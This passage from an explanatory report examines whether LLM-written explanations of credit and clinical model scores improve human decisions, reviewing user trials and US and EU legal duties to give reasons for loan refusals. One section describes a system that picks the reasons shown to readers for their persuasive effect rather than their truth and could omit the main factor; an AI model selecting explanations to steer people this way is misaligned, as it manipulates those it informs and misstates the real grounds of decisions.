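A trial should separately measure how often people accept the model's predictions, how often their final decisions are right, and how often they follow wrong predictions. Higher acceptance is an improvement only if it comes mainly from cases where the model is right.

The closest trial to a lender's situation is by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction. Another had a dashboard with a SHAP chart and four other kinds of explanation. A third got the same explanations through a scripted chatbot, and a fourth through GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods on request and put the results into words. (A fifth group used a modified version of the scripted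 chatbot.)

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Final decision was correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Followed the model when it was right | 76% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 70% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

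The paper does not report how often people followed right and wrong advice. Those two rows follow from the agreement and accuracy figures, given that the model was right in seven of the ten cases.

Every kind of explanation significantly increased agreement with the predictions, but none significantly improved accuracy. People followed right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice when they saw only the prediction, but this difference disappeared with GPT-4. They also gave up correct answers significantly more often with GPT-4 than with the dashboard, though each person saw at most three wrong predictions.

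GPT-4's users also understood the model less well than the other groups with explanations. When they were asked which three features had mattered most to their decision, their answers matched the model's SHAP ranking significantly less closely. The researchers suspect that a good conversation makes people overestimate how well they understand the model.

Participants in this study explored several explanations and took an average of 62 minutes with GPT-4, compared with 22 minutes with the prediction alone, so the study did not isolate the effect of a short narrative. Someone reading two sentences beside a score might react less strongly.

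Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested short written explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants predicted whether people had high incomes or whether students would pass a class. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. GPT-4o wrote the explanations too, but the reader's task was much the same as with a separate classifier and explainer.

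- **Acceptance:** people followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than without one. The increase for the persuasive version was less certain, and the extreme version seemed to have a smaller effect.
- **Accuracy:** explanations made no significant difference.
- **Wrong advice:** much of the extra acceptance came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

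The third trial, *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. The 284 participants received a random forest's predictions about incomes or reoffending. GPT-4, without access to the attributions, explained how each feature might have led to the prediction. Participants saw no explanations, all of them at once, or one at a time. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to explain how every feature supported the prediction, so its text gave readers little help in recognising a wrong one.

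Older forms of explanation have had similar results. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did. They also cite an experiment on mushroom picking in which explanations did help, so the effect may depend on the task.

### Doctors and other professionals

Professionals know more about their cases than online participants do, but this only partly protects them from wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions came without reasons, so the experiment does not show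 whether a written explanation would have helped or hurt.

Research on explanations for clinicians often measures trust instead of decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust in an image classifier by about 18% compared with its diagnoses alone. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP values with LLM text increased their trust. The survey had no comparison group, so the text's contribution is unknown. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review that found mixed results and reported that confusing or poorly matched explanations could lower trust.

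How much clinicians say they trust advice is also a poor guide to whether they follow it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some of the AI advice than in a standard scoring rule, yet they were more likely to follow the AI. According to the title, the decision support improved accuracy, but that overall gain does not show how much the explanations contributed.

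Clinicians may need prose less than the public does. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most cardiovascular staff found SHAP charts intuitive after a brief explanation, and many liked how quickly they could read them. Some wanted the charts to include normal ranges. A hospital should therefore compare an LLM's narrative with a well-labelled chart as well as with a bare prediction.

### Faithful reasons for a wrong prediction

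SHAP values can be computed for wrong scores as well as right ones. A narrative that is faithful to them can therefore accurately explain a bad prediction, and it can read just like the explanation of a good one.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 60%. The two-tree loan model predicts a risk of 55% for an applicant with a high income who wants a large loan, so the lender should accept. But a clerk leaves a digit out of the applicant's income, and the model treats it as low. The predicted risk rises to 73%, and the explainer writes, "We refused this application because of the large amount requested and the applicant's low income."

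This narrative satisfies all three earlier rules for checking text against attributions. It also gives an ordinary reason for refusing a loan, so a busy loan officer might see no need to look further.

An officer who remembers the applicant's salary could spot the mistake, and would spot it faster from the narrative than from the 73% figure alone. Narratives should help most in cases like this, where the reader knows something the classifier does not. This only works if the explainer reports surprising reasons plainly, but explainers are most likely to misreport attributions that sound wrong.

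The energy narratives gave no such clue. Although the LLMs presumably had enough general knowledge to recognise that very low electricity use is odd in winter, they described the corrupted figures as sensible reasons for the forecast. Lukassen and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the prompt may have focused the LLMs too narrowly on the SHAP values.

A classifier can also make wrong predictions from correct data. For example, one trained on salaried borrowers may misjudge people with irregular incomes. The attributions would show how much the income features raised the predicted risk, but not that the pattern the classifier had learned predicts poorly for these people.

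### What might reduce over-reliance

Lukassen and colleagues propose a separate warning for unusual inputs, shown before the narrative. A simple program could flag any feature whose value falls outside the range of, say, 99% of the training data. The reader would then see the warning even if the LLM's narrative downplayed the problem.

They have not tested this, and checking features one at a time would miss many errors. It would not flag the mistyped income, because plenty of applicants have low incomes. It might also miss a falsely low electricity figure for a winter week if that figure would be normal in summer. To catch the second error, the program would have to check whether the values are unusual together.

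Another option is to show how certain the model is. Marusich and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw information about uncertainty than when they saw a prediction alone. But clinicians in the melanoma study gave almost identical trust scores to predictions with high and low confidence (6.95 and 6.96). The two findings can both be right, because those scores measure trust rather than diagnoses. A lender would still need to check that its staff act on the information.

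Asking readers to judge first gives them an independent view to compare with the model's, but this is not enough by itself. All the participants in the loan trial judged first, and those with explanations still abandoned most of their correct answers when the model disagreed. Judging first may have helped somewhat, but we cannot tell from the trial because no participants saw the advice immediately.

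He and colleagues also tried to make people use their first judgment more actively, with a modified chatbot that directed them back to the three features they had named as most important. Participants using it agreed with the model 85% of the time and were right 64% of the time, compared with 89% and 67% for those using the ordinary scripted chatbot. Neither trust nor appropriate reliance improved significantly. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which people relied too much on AI less often when they were forced to think before accepting advice or were taught about an AI's limitations, but those experiments did not use LLM narratives.

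Choosing which reasons to show has better evidence behind it. Li and colleagues built a system that works in three steps.

1. It learns from earlier participants how each kind of reason changes people's decisions.
2. It predicts what the current reader would decide alone, and combines that with the random forest's prediction to produce a target decision.
3. It shows the reasons most likely to move the reader towards the target, and stops when further reasons would not help.

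In a second experiment, people using this system made significantly more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the reasons presented in other ways.

However, the system selects reasons for their effect on the reader, and GPT-4 wrote them without being given the attributions. The benefit does not depend on the reasons being true. A translator that worked this way might omit the factor that most affected a score because mentioning it would move the reader's decision in the wrong direction. The lender could instead show the target decision, since the system already calculates it and the researchers found such combined decisions more accurate than those of either the person or the model alone.

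A lender can test any of these remedies on its own staff by giving loan officers past applications with known outcomes, including some that the classifier got wrong, and randomly varying whether they see a narrative. The main result would be the share of wrong predictions that the officers catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share as large as the one in the energy study, from 30% to 15%, the lender would need about 120 judgments of wrong predictions with narratives and 120 without.

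## Would such an explanation meet a legal duty to give reasons?

An explanation can meet such a duty only if it gives the factors that actually led to the decision. Lending is a good test case, because lenders use boosted trees and must explain refusals. US law requires little more than an accurate list of the main factors, which a lender can produce without an LLM. EU law requires an explanation that the applicant can understand and use to challenge the decision, so clear prose matters more there. Neither law prescribes how to calculate the reasons or prohibits an LLM from writing them.

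### Refusal notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, close an account or make its terms worse. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues official comments on them. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give the reasons or disclose the right to request them within 60 days, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

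The notice must give the principal reasons, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds four points that matter for a classifier:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, even if applicants would not see what it has to do with credit. The example is the age of a car.
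- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

For the applicant who wants a large loan on a low income, "amount requested" and "income" could therefore be enough. A narrative that also describes the direction and size of each factor's effect, along with background reasoning, goes beyond the duty, and each extra claim could be wrong.

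Attributions do not always cover the whole decision. If the classifier puts an applicant in a middle band and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the notice must include reasons from both steps. The officer has to record their own reasons, because no attribution method can recover them from the classifier.

### Two accepted methods can give different reasons

The CFPB allows a lender to choose the principal reasons behind a credit score by picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be that of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

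Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a logistic regression. For such a model, interventional SHAP values measured against all applicants rank the factors in the same order as the comparison with all applicants. Boosted trees do not have separate scores for each factor. SHAP values are a natural extension of the accepted methods, but the comments do not mention them.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason. Suppose a lender uses the two-tree loan model, refuses anyone whose risk is above 60%, and gets equal numbers of the four types of applicant. It refuses only those who want a large loan on a low income. The people who just pass want a large loan on a high income, and their risk is 55%. The refused applicant's SHAP values are:

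| Comparison group | Amount | Income |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Applicants who just passed | 0 | +0.8 |

The main reason for the denial is the loan amount when the applicant is compared with all applicants. When the comparison is with those who just passed, income is the only reason, because those people want large loans too. Both answers are correct, and either a smaller loan or a higher income would have led to approval. Listing both factors would be the cautious choice, but an explainer that receives only one row of the table has no information about the other row.

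### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders have the same duty to give reasons whatever technology they use. A lender could not use a complex algorithm that prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a note, the agency warned that explanations computed after training, such as SHAP values, only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to validate these explanations, which the agency thought might be impossible for some models. A later circular, printed in the Federal Register (2024), covered AI in lending and the agency's sample refusal forms.

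The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and neither is in effect in 2026. They were among 67 documents withdrawn, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its enforcement. It did not single out either circular for criticism, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

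Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The official comments also still apply, and one that the 2022 circular quoted warns lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if it is not the real one. Lenders no longer have explicit federal guidance on validating SHAP values, but they can hardly be sure their reasons are accurate without doing so.

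Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes in three areas: neutral practices with unequal effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. None of them affects the reasons in refusal notices. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, reports a pending lawsuit to overturn the new rule.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

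The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Article 15 lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted these rules in two credit cases.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a bank refused a loan after receiving a score from a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling doesn't directly cover a lender that scores its own applicants. But if such a lender's loan officers almost always follow the classifier, the lender would have a weak argument that a person made the decision.

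*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

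By that standard, a bare table of SHAP values would probably fail because most applicants could not understand it. A fluent narrative based only on the table might also leave out what the court suggested. In an example from Van den Bulck and colleagues, a refusal letter written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the loan's 48-month length as the main reason and compares it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. That is more than Regulation B requires, but the quoted part does not show how short the loan would have had to be for approval.

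To find out, the lender has to run the classifier again with different inputs. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 50%. The applicant who wants a large loan on a low income has a risk of 73%. A smaller loan would have reduced it to 14% and led to approval, but a higher income would have reduced it only to 55%, which is still a refusal. Once the lender has calculated this, an LLM or a template can put it into a sentence.

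### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring of individuals. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers cases in which a loan officer makes the final decision. Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 86 might not cover a European version of OCBC's money-mule system.

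The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems but leaves Article 86 unchanged. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026.

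Private lenders probably do not have this duty yet. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, including every credit classifier now in use, unless their design changes significantly after that. This is only a reading of the text, and a court could decide that the right already applies.

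A lender that introduces a new classifier after 2 December 2027 will have the duty. It is less clear whether retraining an old one would count as a significant change. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of that term, which covers changes to the system's purpose and unplanned changes that affect compliance. Routine retraining on new loans might therefore not count.

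Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. For many consumer loans, that right may matter sooner than Article 86.

Van den Bulck and colleagues cite Article 86 as a reason explanations of refusals matter. Article 86 does not mention feature attributions or prescribe a format, so it is an inference that a narrative based on SHAP values would satisfy it.

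### Which part of the system contains the legal reason?

A lender that uses the paired design has a decision rule, an attribution table and a narrative. Regulation B refers to factors "actually considered or scored", which suggests that the true reason is found in the decision rule, meaning the trees, the cut-off and any other rules the lender applies. The attribution table is the lender's evidence about that rule. If the lender sends the narrative to the applicant, the narrative is the statement that must be accurate.

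On this reading, a false narrative would still fail even if the lender's files held an accurate table. A narrative that matches the table could also fail if the table misses the real reason. For example, if a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the notice must mention the bankruptcy even if the trees hardly used it. Geng and colleagues similarly note that SHAP values can inform the review of a refusal but do not make the reasons legally sufficient without further validation and controls.

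A US notice does not have to give the direction of each factor's effect, but a reversed sign can still make it inaccurate. If a high income lowered the applicant's risk and the narrative gives income as a reason for refusal, the applicant gets a false reason. The narrative that Pratama and Tseng checked made this error and also omitted the loan amount, which was the largest driver. It would very likely have failed as a refusal notice on both counts.

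Errors that affect one group more than others raise a separate problem, because ECOA bars discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. Under the 2026 version of Regulation B, unequal effects alone no longer create liability. But if a lender puts applicants' race in the prompt and the explainer gives them different explanations, an applicant could argue that the lender treated them differently because of race. The lender can avoid that argument by leaving race out of the prompt.

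### Loan grades and other composite features

Citing "loan grade" as a reason can give the applicant very little information, even when the grade affected the classifier's score most. If the lender assigned the grade itself, the reason is close to "you did not reach our qualifying score", which Regulation B rejects. In a CFPB example, an applicant is refused because of delinquent debts. The notice must mention those debts, and disclosing only that the lender used a credit report is not enough.

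The safer approach is to trace the grade back to its inputs. If the lender has the formula for the grade, it can treat the formula and the trees as one model and compute attributions for inputs such as past defaults. The lender may not have the formula if an outside agency supplied the grade. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose a credit score it used, with up to four key factors behind it (five if credit inquiries are one of them). Those factors do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires. In the EU, the agency may have to give the applicant a separate explanation if the lender relied heavily on the agency's score.

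### Templates and glass-box models on the same test

A template or a glass-box model removes some of these problems but not all of them.

| Task | Boosted trees with an LLM | Boosted trees with a template | EBM with a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the factors behind the score | Depends on the attribution method | Depends on the attribution method | Exact, except for shared effects |
| Report them correctly | Some errors, even with checks | Correct if the phrases are | Correct if the phrases are |
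| Explain a loan grade | Needs the grade's inputs | Needs the grade's inputs | Needs the grade's inputs |
| Find what would change the decision | Run the classifier again | Run the classifier again | Recalculate from the tables |

A template has a clear advantage for a US notice because the lender needs only a few accurate factor names. The template must have a phrase for every feature that could be a principal reason. If the right phrase is missing and the software uses the nearest one, the lender makes the same mistake as someone who ticks the closest reason on a form.

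An EBM, which is nearly as accurate as boosted trees for most yes-or-no predictions, also removes the concern that the explanation only approximates the model. It doesn't settle how to divide an effect that comes from two factors together, and the official comments don't explain this either. In the two-tree loan model, for example, 0.8 of the applicant's score comes from the combination of a large loan and a low income. The lender can avoid the problem by listing both factors.
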